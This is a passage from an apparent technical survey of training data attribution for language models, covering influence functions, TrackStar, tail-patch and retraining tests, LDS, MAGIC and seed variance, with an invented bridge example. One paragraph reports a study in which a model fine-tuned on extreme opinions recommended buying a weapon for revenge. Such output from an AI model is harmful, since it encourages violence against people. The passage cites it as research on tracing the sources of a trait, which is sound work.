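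Chang and colleagues also traced the model's wrong answers to 1,592 of the prompts. For 28.5% of these answers, at least one of the top ten passages supported the answer. Many of the answers were correct in another sense. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while TREx listed him as a comedian. But only 7.1% of all passages supported the wrong answer, and far more matched just part of a name. When the model gets a fact wrong, it is often guessing, and there may be no document it learned the answer from.

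### Facts and procedures

Looking for a document that states the answer sometimes makes little sense. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems. They searched for each answer in its 500 most influential documents, using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the hits by hand.

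For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. For the mathematical problems, it appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, the sample contained documents with the answers to intermediate steps, but they ranked below the top 500, so a lack of such documents doesn't fully explain the result.

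The influential documents for these problems often showed how to solve them. For example, 20 problems asked for the slope of a line through two points. A formula or code for calculating slopes appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of these problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap.

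If a model calculates a slope and then names a page with the same numbers and result, the page supports the answer, but it is probably not where the model learned to calculate slopes. Opening dates are different, because no general procedure will produce a year such as 1931. One of the factual questions in the study asked when the Beinecke Library opened.

The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues point out that the most influential documents for the mathematical problems could therefore be missing, but they consider this less likely because the documents they found were so clearly relevant.

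### How the query loss rewards incidental matches

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) offers one reason why influence methods retrieve loosely related text. A standard influence function measures how a training document affects the loss on one particular response. A document that makes any part of that response more likely lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with the behavior the researcher is studying.

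Their example comes from a model they fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary and extreme opinions. When asked about taking revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and added remarks about identity checks, privacy and free speech law. The researchers grouped the training examples by topic, using features they extracted from a language model. The standard influence function ranked legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences among the most influential topics. The legal terms match some of the response's wording, but none of the three topics explains why the model encouraged violence.

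Concept Influence replaces the query loss with a measure of how strongly the model's internal state points in a direction associated with a trait, here "evil". With this measure, the top topics included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of the influence came from the extreme examples. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining reduced the trait more when this method ranked them than when the standard one did, although the difference was small on a real dataset of conversations.

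This is not straightforward to apply to fact tracing, because Kowal and colleagues studied broad traits introduced by fine-tuning, and a single fact such as "the Marrow Bridge opened in 1931" has no obvious direction. The problem also affects factual queries less, because the loss covers only the answer and TrackStar already corrects for what all the queries have in common.

### Two explanations for the gap

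The gap between support and influence may be real, because a model's answer depends on names, common patterns and indirect evidence as well as on documents that state the fact. If so, influence is the right measure of what the model learned from, and support is only a convenient proxy. The best evidence for this explanation is the labeled sentences' low score on the tail-patch test. The test measures an actual change in the model, so a bad estimate of influence can't be the reason for the low score.

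Alternatively, supporting documents may have had a lot of influence that the estimators missed. In the test on Wikipedia sentences, changes that raised MRR often raised the tail-patch score too. Rescaling the gradients raised MRR from 0.064 to 0.266 and the tail-patch score from +0.35 to +0.65, and TrackStar raised them further, to 0.365 and +0.90. This would be surprising if influential documents were mostly not the ones that state the fact. Yu and colleagues similarly found that correcting for saturation helped to find planted sources and, in a separate retraining test, to identify documents whose removal made the model forget facts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, MRR was also still rising as TrackStar kept more values from each gradient, but Chang and colleagues stopped at 65,536 values because the index for C4 already took up 87 terabytes.

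So some of the gap must come from weak estimators. How much is harder to determine, but two further pieces of evidence help.

#### Larger models

Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and found that TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and over the course of training. They conclude that better models rely more on documents that state the fact. If so, the gap between documents that state a fact and documents that influence the model should shrink as models improve.

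The rise probably doesn't mean that TrackStar works better on larger models, although their gradients could distinguish facts more clearly. TrackStar compresses every model's gradients to at most 65,536 numbers, so it loses the most detail on the largest model, which should make its task harder. The rise probably isn't due to larger models knowing more of the facts either, since the largest model's MRR was about the same for facts it got right (0.358) as for those it got wrong (0.379).

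Ruis and colleagues found the answer less often among the top documents for their larger model, which seems to suggest the opposite. However, only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models, and the larger model's questions were more obscure.

On balance, the scaling result favors Chang and colleagues' interpretation, but even in their largest model, the labeled sentences had less effect than the text TrackStar retrieved.

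#### One step at the end of training

The tail-patch test measures the finished model, which may already have learned the fact. If the model learned the date from the encyclopedia article early in training, another training step on the article may add little, so the test would give the article a low score.

The results for facts that the model got right and wrong suggest that this matters:

| Sentences | Facts the model got right (points) | Facts the model got wrong (points) |
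|---|---|---|
| Labeled as supporting | +0.32 | +1.10 |
| Retrieved by BM25 | +0.30 | +0.66 |
| Retrieved by TrackStar | +0.69 | +1.42 |

TrackStar's sentences had 2.2 times the effect of the labeled ones for facts the model already knew, but only 1.3 times for facts it didn't know. Supporting sentences therefore come much closer to TrackStar's in effect when the model still has something to learn from them. But BM25's choices had less than half the effect of TrackStar's in both groups, so prior knowledge can't fully explain the gap.

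The comparison also favors TrackStar, which searches 19.6 million sentences for those whose gradients best match the query's in the finished model. The test then measures the effect of one gradient step on that same model. The labeled sentences were chosen only because they state the fact, so it is not very surprising that such a large search finds sentences with a bigger effect. The result doesn't show that the labeled sentences taught the model little.

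TrackStar's advantage doesn't guarantee success. The plain dot product is the most direct estimate of the effect of one training step, but the passages it retrieved from C4 scored only +0.04. Chang and colleagues were somewhat surprised that rescaling helped so much, because rescaling favors passages specific to the query over those with a large overall effect. They concluded that the correction mainly removes noise.

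*LoRIF* (2026) compares the tail-patch test with a more compute-intensive one, which involves retraining a small model on random halves of its data and checking whether the attribution scores predict the results. The two tests mostly ranked the methods in the same order. The clearest exception was a method that compares the model's internal representations and uses no gradients. The researchers suspect that such a method doesn't find the examples that change the parameters most in a single step. BM25 uses no gradients either, so the tail-patch test may underrate it too.

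Tail-patch scores from different papers are usually not comparable. Chang and colleagues train on one passage at a time, while *LoRIF* trains on all the top passages in a single step, eight for one model and 48 for another. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses 128 at once and reports the change in log-probability. An increase in probability from 0.02 to 0.04 and one from 0.90 to 0.92 are both 2 percentage points, but the first raises its natural logarithm by 0.69 and the second by 0.02.

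### When a model names a supporting document

Suppose the model names the encyclopedia article as its source, and a search finds the article in the corpus, with the year given as 1931. If the documents that state a fact really do differ from the ones that influence the model, this is only weak evidence that the article influenced the model, and a low influence score would be a reason to doubt the model's claim about its source. If the apparent difference comes mostly from inaccurate influence estimates, a low score is little reason to rule out the article, and it remains a good candidate.

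An article's low TrackStar score, or its absence from TrackStar's top ten, is poor evidence that the model didn't learn from it. On C4, BM25 found a supporting passage for 84.5% of the facts and TrackStar for 51.5%. Barring errors by the entailment model, at least 33% of the facts had a supporting passage in C4 but none in TrackStar's top ten.

Supporting documents are also stronger evidence of influence when the fact is hard to guess. A probability of 0.95 for 1931 would be hard to explain without documents that connect the year with the Marrow Bridge. The user could ask the model about an invented bridge with a similar name. If the model is just as confident that this bridge opened in 1931, its answer about the Marrow Bridge probably comes from a general pattern. If it is much less confident, the 41 supporting documents probably influenced that answer as a group, but the user still doesn't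 know whether the article contributed more than the other 40 pages.

A place of death is easier to guess. If the model had cited a biography of Alemayehu Shumye, a search might well have found it in the corpus, with Addis Ababa as his place of death. The model could still have guessed the city from his first name without learning anything from the biography.

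## Removing a source and retraining

In the tail-patch test, researchers train a finished model for one more step. In a retraining test, they instead remove the suspected sources from the corpus, train a new model on the rest, and check whether it gives the same answer. The result depends heavily on which documents they remove.

### The procedure

For the Marrow Bridge, the test has five steps:

1. Choose the suspected set. It could be the encyclopedia article alone, all 41 documents that give the date, or every document that mentions the bridge.
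2. Find every document in the set. This takes a filter that covers the bridge's other names and rewordings of the claim, such as "first crossed in 1931".
3. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, with the same settings.
4. Ask both models for the date in several wordings, and compare how probable they find 1931 and other years.
5. Ask both models about facts whose sources are still in the corpus. If the filtered model does worse on these too, the removal has damaged it more generally.

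The second step takes the most care. Sindlinger and colleagues ran this kind of test on thousands of facts. They collected each name's aliases from the database Wikidata, along with words like "French" for France, and added their own list of countries and capitals. They still had to drop 13 facts from each corpus, such as "Mexico City is the capital of Mexico", because no filter could tell the two names apart.

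Deleting documents also shortens the corpus. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, avoided this by replacing each removed document with an unrelated one, which had exactly the same number of tokens in over 96% of cases. The rest of the training text and its order stayed the same. A third option is to keep the documents and hide the names. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events, so that the models can't connect any fact with a name.

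For the fourth step, Sindlinger and colleagues used three wordings per fact, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". For all three, a model had to rank the correct answer above every other option, of which there were about 31 on average. This makes lucky guesses rare, but a model can be counted as having lost a fact because it failed on a single wording.

As a second control, the fifth step can include removing a similar amount of text at random. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, the study of Persian text, this barely changed accuracy, so the losses in the main experiment came from the content of the removed text rather than the amount.

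### Filtering facts out of two corpora

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with 356 million parameters on two corpora. One was 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text from the Common Corpus collection, and the other was English Wikipedia, with 4.8 billion tokens. They tested the models on facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, appear together in at least ten sentences of the corpus.

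For every such fact that the full model knew, they removed every sentence containing both names. They also removed sentences containing only one of the names, unless that name appeared in at least 30,000 sentences, because removing every mention of a name like France would have changed the corpus too much. The filter removed 0.61% of the sentences in Common Corpus and 1.20% of those in Wikipedia. They then trained one new model on each filtered corpus.

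| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Accuracy of the full model | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy of the filtered model | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Both models right | 61 | 398 |
| Only the full model right | 52 | 261 |
| Only the filtered model right | 30 | 158 |
| Both models wrong | 458 | 2,404 |

On Common Corpus, the filtered model lost 52 of the 113 facts that the full model knew, or 46%. On Wikipedia, it lost 261 of 659, or 40%. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, but this understates the effect of the removal because the full model never knew most of the facts in the table.

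Facts that only the filtered model got right also reduce the overall drop. The filter didn't target these facts, because the full model had them wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about one answer can make another answer more likely. With fewer mentions of Warsaw, for example, Prague may become the top choice for the capital of the Czech Republic. Some gains and losses may also be due to chance, since each model comes from a single training run.

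Even so, the filtered models kept more than half of the facts the filter was meant to remove. Filtering worked better for some rules of grammar. When the researchers removed sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself", accuracy at choosing the right pronoun fell from 75.0% to 49.9%, where guessing would give 50%. A simple filter can find nearly all reflexive pronouns because there are only a few of them, while evidence for a fact can take many more forms.

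### Why some facts survive

A retrained model can still know a fact because the filter missed some of its sources. For example, an article may name the bridge in one sentence and give the date in the next. In the Persian study, the researchers suspected that their model learned facts across sentences, so their main experiment used a stricter filter that targeted the subject of each fact. A model may also guess correctly from a name or related facts.

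Nadkarni and colleagues compared a narrow filter with a broad one. They used two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose developers publish checkpoints and the training data in order. They picked facts that a model first got right at a particular checkpoint and still got right later. They then replaced documents in the training data used just before that checkpoint and repeated that part of the training.

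The narrow filter replaced documents that mention both names, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the stretch. Accuracy fell, but it was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points higher than a baseline that always picks the most common answer to that type of question. The broad filter, which replaced every document that mentions either name, completely suppressed learning of those facts, but it replaced 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed with either filter.

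The repeated stretches were only 150 or 500 training steps long, so the models may have partly learned the facts from earlier documents. Earlier learning can't explain why facts survived in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, because they trained their filtered models from scratch. Missed sources and good guesses are more likely explanations there.

Names are also an imprecise way to find the documents that state a fact. When Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 read a sample of the documents that mention both names, only a fraction contained enough information to answer the question. For questions that don't reduce to two names, they ranked documents using either BM25 or an embedding search and replaced the top 1,000 for each question. The table shows accuracy in percent on questions that the models had learned by the end of the original stretch.

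| Test | Model | Original data | Without BM25's documents | Without embedding search's documents | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| SciQ | 1B | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| SciQ | 7B | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

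In every row, removing BM25's documents lowered accuracy more than removing those found by embedding search. BM25 had looked weak on the tail-patch test, but here its documents clearly mattered as a group while the model was still learning. The comparison with embedding search is less clear because BM25's documents contained more text. On MMLU with the smaller model, they made up 17.9% of the tokens, compared with 10.9% for embedding search.

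The Marrow Bridge has a rare name, so removing every document that mentions it would barely change the corpus. But the result would be hard to interpret. A model trained without the name could not connect it with a year, so its failure to give the date would not show that the original model learned the date from the 41 documents that contain it.

Changing the year to 1934 in those 41 documents would be a better test. If a model trained on the altered documents answers 1934, it almost certainly learned the date from them. If it still answers 1931, the search probably missed a source. Nadkarni and colleagues similarly swapped male and female pronouns in documents that mention certain professions, which changed less than 1% of the tokens and reduced the models' gender bias.

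### Do influence methods find the removed text?

The removed sentences probably mattered for the 52 and 261 facts that only the full model knew in the retraining test. Sindlinger and colleagues used these facts to test three influence methods: TrackStar, the cosine of compressed gradients, and K-FAC (a version of EK-FAC that doesn't remeasure the curvatures). For each fact, the methods ranked a sample of 5 million sentences plus the sentences that the filter had removed for that fact.

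At best, 35% of the top ten sentences were correct on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. But a sentence counted as correct only if it contained both names, and the filter had also removed many sentences that contained only one. A method could therefore rank a removed sentence first and have it marked wrong.

This matters because, with K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, while 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame this on rescaling gradients to length 1, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Other results contained a phrase like "capital of" with a different answer or no relevant name.

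Sentences with one name may have influenced the model, for instance by teaching it which cities are common answers, or the influence method may have identified them by mistake. The retraining test can't show which, because the filter removed them along with the sentences that contain both names. Training a third model with only the sentences that contain both names removed would help separate the effects of the two kinds of sentence.

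BM25 did worse on facts here than the best influence method, although it had done better in several earlier tests. The main reason is probably how the researchers ranked the sentences. They scored each one by a difference:

contrast(d) = score(d, correct answer) − score(d, wrong answer)

This is a serious handicap for a BM25 search. BM25 adds up a separate contribution from each query word, so any word that appears in both versions of the query cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. In the earlier three-document example, the encyclopedia article scored 0.926 for "Marrow Bridge opened 1931". It would score 0.714 for "Marrow Bridge opened 1929". The difference of 0.212 is exactly the contribution of "1931".

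With the same word weights, a six-word sentence about an election in 1931 would also get 0.212. The bridge's name no longer counts, even though a rare name usually makes BM25 so effective. Gradients don't cancel this way, because the gradient for "1931" depends on the words before it.

When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct answer alone, BM25 improved substantially, but the influence methods' results on facts changed little. Their main comparison is therefore poor evidence that influence methods find sources better than text search.

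### How much one more mention helps

Tests that remove a single document are rare, but researchers have studied how a model's accuracy on a fact depends on how often the training data mentions it. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both entities in each fact. Their most accurate model, with 360 million parameters, got 32.7% of facts right among those with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 85.4% among those with more.

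They fitted a curve to the results:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of sentences with both names, and α measures how efficiently a model learns from them. For the most accurate model, α is 0.120. With no such sentences, the formula gives a 12% chance of a correct answer. Christoph and colleagues suggest that these correct answers could come from mentions they failed to count, related facts, or educated guesses.

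The chance is 43.8% with 41 sentences and 43.6% with 40. Removing one sentence therefore lowers the chance by about 0.2 percentage points, while removing all 41 lowers it by 32 points.

These figures compare different facts, and nobody removed a sentence from the training data to obtain them. Facts that come up often may also be easier for other reasons, such as having answers that are easy to guess. An earlier paper, *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022), also linked the number of joint mentions to what models answer. Sindlinger and colleagues say it establishes a causal connection, but Nadkarni and colleagues, whose team includes Elazar, list it among studies that use observational data.

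Both descriptions can be right, because researchers can estimate a causal effect from existing data, though the estimate depends on assumptions about how frequent and rare facts differ. The retraining experiments rely on fewer assumptions and support the same general conclusion, that joint mentions help a model learn a fact but other things help too.

### One date with 41 sources

The same pattern creates a problem for the Marrow Bridge. Suppose that researchers retrain the model twice and get these probabilities for 1931 (the numbers are invented):

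| Training data | Probability of 1931 |
|---|---|
| All 41 sources | 0.90 |
| All except the encyclopedia article | 0.89 |
| None of the 41 sources | 0.10 |

A leave-one-out test removes a single document and retrains the model. For the article, the effect is 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01, which would be hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs. Such a small effect doesn't rule out that the model learned the date from the article.

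But the same reasoning would apply to every other page. If removing any one of the 41 documents lowers the probability by 0.01, the individual effects add up to 0.41, but removing all of them together lowers it by 0.80. If each individual effect were zero, someone who relied on leave-one-out tests would conclude that the model had not learned the date from any of the documents.

A leave-one-out test measures whether the model still gives the date when the article is removed from its training data but the forty other pages remain. This differs from whether the model learned the date from the article, which is what the user wants to know. Sindlinger and colleagues note that other researchers have criticized leave-one-out effects for missing how documents act together.

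Removing all 41 documents gives a much clearer result. The probability falls from 0.90 to 0.10, roughly what a model might get by guessing, so the model learned the date from these documents. However, the result would be the same if the model had learned it entirely from the forty pages and not from the article.

To measure the article's effect by itself, the researchers could remove the forty pages and keep the article. Suppose the probability of 1931 is then 0.60. Adding the article raises the probability by 0.50 when the training data has none of the sources, but by only 0.01 when it already has the forty pages. Both figures are correct measurements of the article's effect.

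Researchers can't test every combination, because 41 documents form about 2.2 trillion groups. They have to choose a few that matter for the claim. For example, if some of the forty pages copied their text from the article, it makes sense to remove the article and its copies together.

Exact copies are easy to find. Sindlinger and colleagues removed repeated sentences from their sample of Common Corpus before training, partly because duplicates make attribution difficult. This reduced the sample from 340.9 million sentences to 162.7 million. But their method caught only identical sentences, so pages that give the bridge's date in different words would all have stayed.

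### Why there may be no single true answer

The Shapley value is one way to divide the credit. It is the average amount by which the article raises the probability when the 41 documents are added one by one, taken over every possible order. If the documents are interchangeable, each gets an equal share of the total effect, 0.80/41, or about 0.02. The shares add up to the total, but the equal split follows from the rule and isn't evidence of what happened in this training run.

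In the original run, the article's contribution depended on how much the model had already learned from the other pages before it was trained on the article. A retraining test can't show how much it had learned by then, because the new model learns from different data and goes through different parameter values.

Whether "I learned it from this article" is true therefore depends on what it means. It could mean that the model needed the article, that the article would have been enough by itself, or that the article raised the claim's probability when the model trained on it. With these numbers, the first is false, the second is plausible, and the third depends on the order of the documents.

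The statement would still be false on all three readings if adding the article never changed the probability of 1931, whichever other documents were in the corpus. A less specific statement would be easier to check. For example, the fall from 0.90 to 0.10 would be strong evidence that the model learned the date from pages about the Marrow Bridge.

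## How much influence scores vary

Retraining tests take too much computation for routine use, so a user who wants to check the encyclopedia article is more likely to have an influence score. The score can mislead even if the software works as intended. It may estimate something other than what the user wants to know, estimate it poorly, or reflect chance events in training, such as the order of the documents.

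### A good estimate of the wrong thing

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) showed that influence functions often poorly predict how a neural network would change if developers retrained it without a document, which is the natural way to read an influence score. The functions come much closer to the effect of adjusting the finished model to give the document less weight, with a penalty for changing the model's parameters and its other outputs. Grosse and colleagues used this small adjustment to judge EK-FAC.

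In the Marrow Bridge example, an influence function's estimate can differ considerably from the result of retraining. Suppose the model was trained on the article early, and this made it easier to learn the date from the forty other pages. A model retrained without the article would not have that advantage. An influence function adjusts the finished model, which has already benefited from the article, so it could give the article a low score even if the calculation is correct.

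*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks tested. The paper gives three reasons: the inverse Hessian is hard to approximate for large models, fine-tuning may not have converged, and a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behavior. A better approximation would fix only the first problem. But influence functions may work better than these results suggest, since gradient methods found far more of CATT's planted sources after changes to the loss and to how they combine token scores.

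### Checking predictions on groups of documents

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced alongside TRAK, measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining. A researcher chooses random groups of documents and retrains the model without each group in turn. The predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its documents' scores. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual effects, which compares only their ranks. It is 1 if the rankings match, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed.

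Suppose a method gives the encyclopedia article a score of 6, web pages A and B scores of 3 and 2, the list of bridges 1, and a page that dates the bridge to 1934 a score of −2. The scores estimate how much the query loss would rise without each document, in hundredths. The researcher removes five pairs (the results are invented):

| Removed documents | Predicted rise | Actual rise | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Squared difference in rank |
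|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article and page A | 9 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pages A and B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Article and 1934 page | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Page B and list | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| List and 1934 page | −1 | −2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With n groups and no ties, the score is

LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70

Removing the article and page A together raised the loss by 20 instead of the predicted 9, perhaps because when only one was removed, the other partly made up for it. This error doesn't lower the LDS, because the pair still ranks first. A high LDS therefore doesn't mean that a method predicts the size of an effect correctly. In real tests, the groups also contain many documents, so errors in individual scores can cancel out.

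The choice of groups matters too. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on about 44,800 items from Wikipedia. They then retrained it without each of 100 random groups:

| Method | LDS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.979 | ±0.010 |
| EK-FAC | 0.318 | ±0.188 |
| TrackStar | 0.164 | ±0.198 |

TrackStar's interval includes zero and overlaps with EK-FAC's, so a hundred retrained models were too few to show which is more accurate. When the researchers instead sorted the documents by score and removed consecutive blocks, all three methods reached correlations of at least 0.7. Blocks from the top and bottom of a ranking differ much more than random groups do, so they are easier to put in order. TrackStar can therefore seem almost useless or fairly good on the same model, depending on how the removed documents are grouped.

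### Following the training run

MAGIC's near-perfect score comes from following the whole training run instead of examining only the finished model. To see why this matters, consider a model trained by plain gradient descent that reads document d at step s and finishes at step T. Removing d from that one step changes the final query loss by approximately

η ∇L(q, θ_T) · [(I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{s+1})] ∇L(d, θ_s)

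where the step size η is constant, Hₜ is the Hessian at step t, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a gradient unchanged. The product in brackets describes how later training changes the document's effect. In a direction where the curvature is 2 and the step size is 0.1, each later step multiplies the remaining effect by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. About 11% is left after ten steps and almost nothing after fifty. In a flat direction, where the curvature is 0, the whole effect remains. TracIn's formula leaves this product out, so it treats an effect early in training as if it lasted.

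SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, approximates the product. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. It falls between an influence function, which uses a single checkpoint, and a calculation that follows every step. But it doesn't necessarily find planted facts better. Yu and colleagues found that its recall on CATT's invented functions stayed below 0.35 with the usual scoring.

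*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes a method that differentiates through every step. It gives each training document a weight of 1 and calculates how the final query loss would respond to a small change in each weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls the resulting list of numbers a metagradient. Removing a document lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in the loss is

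change in L(q) ≈ −Σ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the metagradient's entry for document i and the sum runs over the removed documents. One metagradient is enough to predict the effect of removing any group, but every new question needs its own.

To compute a metagradient, the software has to train the model and then work backward through training, recomputing steps that it didn't store. Answering one question therefore takes more computation than an ordinary training run, and how much more depends on how much is stored. Quirke and colleagues describe one scheme in which computation grows as N log N and disk space as log N, where N is the number of training steps. In another, computation grows in proportion to N, so each question takes a fixed multiple of the computation for a training run, but disk space grows as √N. For a run of 10,000 steps, √N is 100 and log₂ N is about 13, although the actual amounts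 also depend on constants omitted here.

MAGIC's accuracy also depends on the conditions of the test. Small numerical errors can build up when the software works backward through many steps, and developers may have to change how they train the model to prevent this. Quirke and colleagues also used the same random seed in every run. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the documents, so fixing it means the test measures only the effect of changing the data. A method could hardly predict individual retraining results this well if each run used a new seed.

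Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that influence functions converge with methods that follow every training step if training goes on long enough and meets certain conditions, including step sizes that shrink over time. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training. EK-FAC's much lower LDS on GPT-2 suggests that fine-tuning is far from this limit, or that EK-FAC approximates the Hessian badly. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

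#### Errors along the way

Methods that follow the training run can also be inaccurate. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed single examples from one training step, repeated the rest of training, and compared the results with the methods' predictions. They grouped the errors by cause: a formula that doesn't match the actual training procedure, approximations within the formula, and computer effects such as rounding, which caused relatively small errors.

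The largest mismatch was the optimizer. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale each parameter's step. A removed document therefore also affects later steps through these averages. The table shows the Spearman correlation with the actual effects for the standard formula and for one that Deng and colleagues derived for AdamW:

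| Model | Step size | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula roughly doubled the correlation for both models, but a larger step size lowered it again. Both formulas assume that removing a document has a linear effect, which is less accurate when each step moves the parameters further. The errors also accumulate over the remaining steps. In tests on small image networks, the AdamW formula ranked examples from the last few steps almost perfectly and examples from earlier steps less accurately.

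This is a problem for tracing facts from pretraining, because far more training usually follows them than follows planted facts. Deng and colleagues tested no model larger than Llama 3.2 1B and did not apply their analysis to MAGIC. They also derived a formula that estimates, without retraining, which examples have the least accurate scores. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors in the image networks, so it could eventually help users decide which scores to distrust.

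### The same data with another seed

Even an exact method would give different influence scores for different training runs. Training twice on the same documents with different random seeds produces two different models, and removing a document may affect one more than the other. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat a trained model as a random draw from all the models that training on the data could have produced. They compare the distribution of models trained with the document to the distribution of models trained without it.

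Because outcomes vary between training runs, influence can be defined in more than one way. Mean influence is the difference between the average outcomes with and without the document, and it is what the LDS measures if the researcher averages over seeds. A document can also change how much the outcomes vary. Suppose every model trained with the article gives 1931 a probability of 0.80. Without the article, half of the models give it 0.95 and the other half 0.65. The mean is still 0.80, so the article has no mean influence, although it makes the result much more predictable. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case, where removing one example barely changed the average prediction but sharply increased the variation between runs.

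Variation between runs may also explain why influence methods seem to fail at predicting leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that such tests are "not broken, just noisy", because one document changes the distribution so little. A rough calculation shows how much this matters for the Marrow Bridge. In the earlier example, removing the article lowered the probability of 1931 from 0.90 to 0.89. Assume that the probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. With n runs for each version of the data, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

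0.05 × √(2/n)

For a difference of 0.01 to be twice its standard error, n has to be 200, so the researcher would need 400 trained models to detect the article's effect. Removing all 41 sources lowered the probability by 0.80, a difference she could easily see with a single pair of models.

Influence scores also vary between training runs. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all gave noticeably different scores when only the order of the training data changed. It proposes measuring influence with a statistical test that compares the distribution of gradient dot products between the query and the training data before and after removing a document. The document counts as influential only if the two distributions differ by more than the randomness of training would explain.

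Whether this variation is an error depends on what is being predicted. *MAGIC* distinguishes between predicting how one specific model would have behaved if trained on different data and predicting how a newly trained model would behave. Someone who could predict specific models perfectly for many seeds could average the results to predict a new one. But a method that predicts only the average may be wrong about every individual model.

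"Where did this model learn the date?" is a question about one model. If the article mattered in that model's training run but not in others, a low average influence score over seeds would be correct but would not answer the question. Additional seeds are more useful for general claims, such as that models usually learn the dates of bridges from encyclopedia articles.

### When methods disagree

A user could try several methods instead of repeating one, and see whether they agree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested agreement among 12 methods, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, one of which came from DATE-LM. For each model and dataset, they used every method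 to score 1,000 random documents.

Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and gradient and embedding methods were practically uncorrelated. The pattern was similar across models. Even within the gradient family, plain gradient similarity and a Hessian-corrected version had negligible correlation on average.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when a shared-word method was paired with an embedding method. The gradient methods with and without the Hessian predicted each other's rankings well, even though their average correlation was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement on the relative importance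 of individual documents.

A less reassuring explanation is that the test can give high accuracy even when rankings are reversed. For each query, it fits a single weight to the difference in scores, and this weight can be negative, so a method that ranks the documents in exactly the opposite order would be a perfect predictor. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero suggests that the two methods agree on some queries and give roughly reversed rankings on others. For a user, a reversed ranking is worse than an unrelated one, because the documents that one method scores as most helpful are the ones that the other scores as most harmful.

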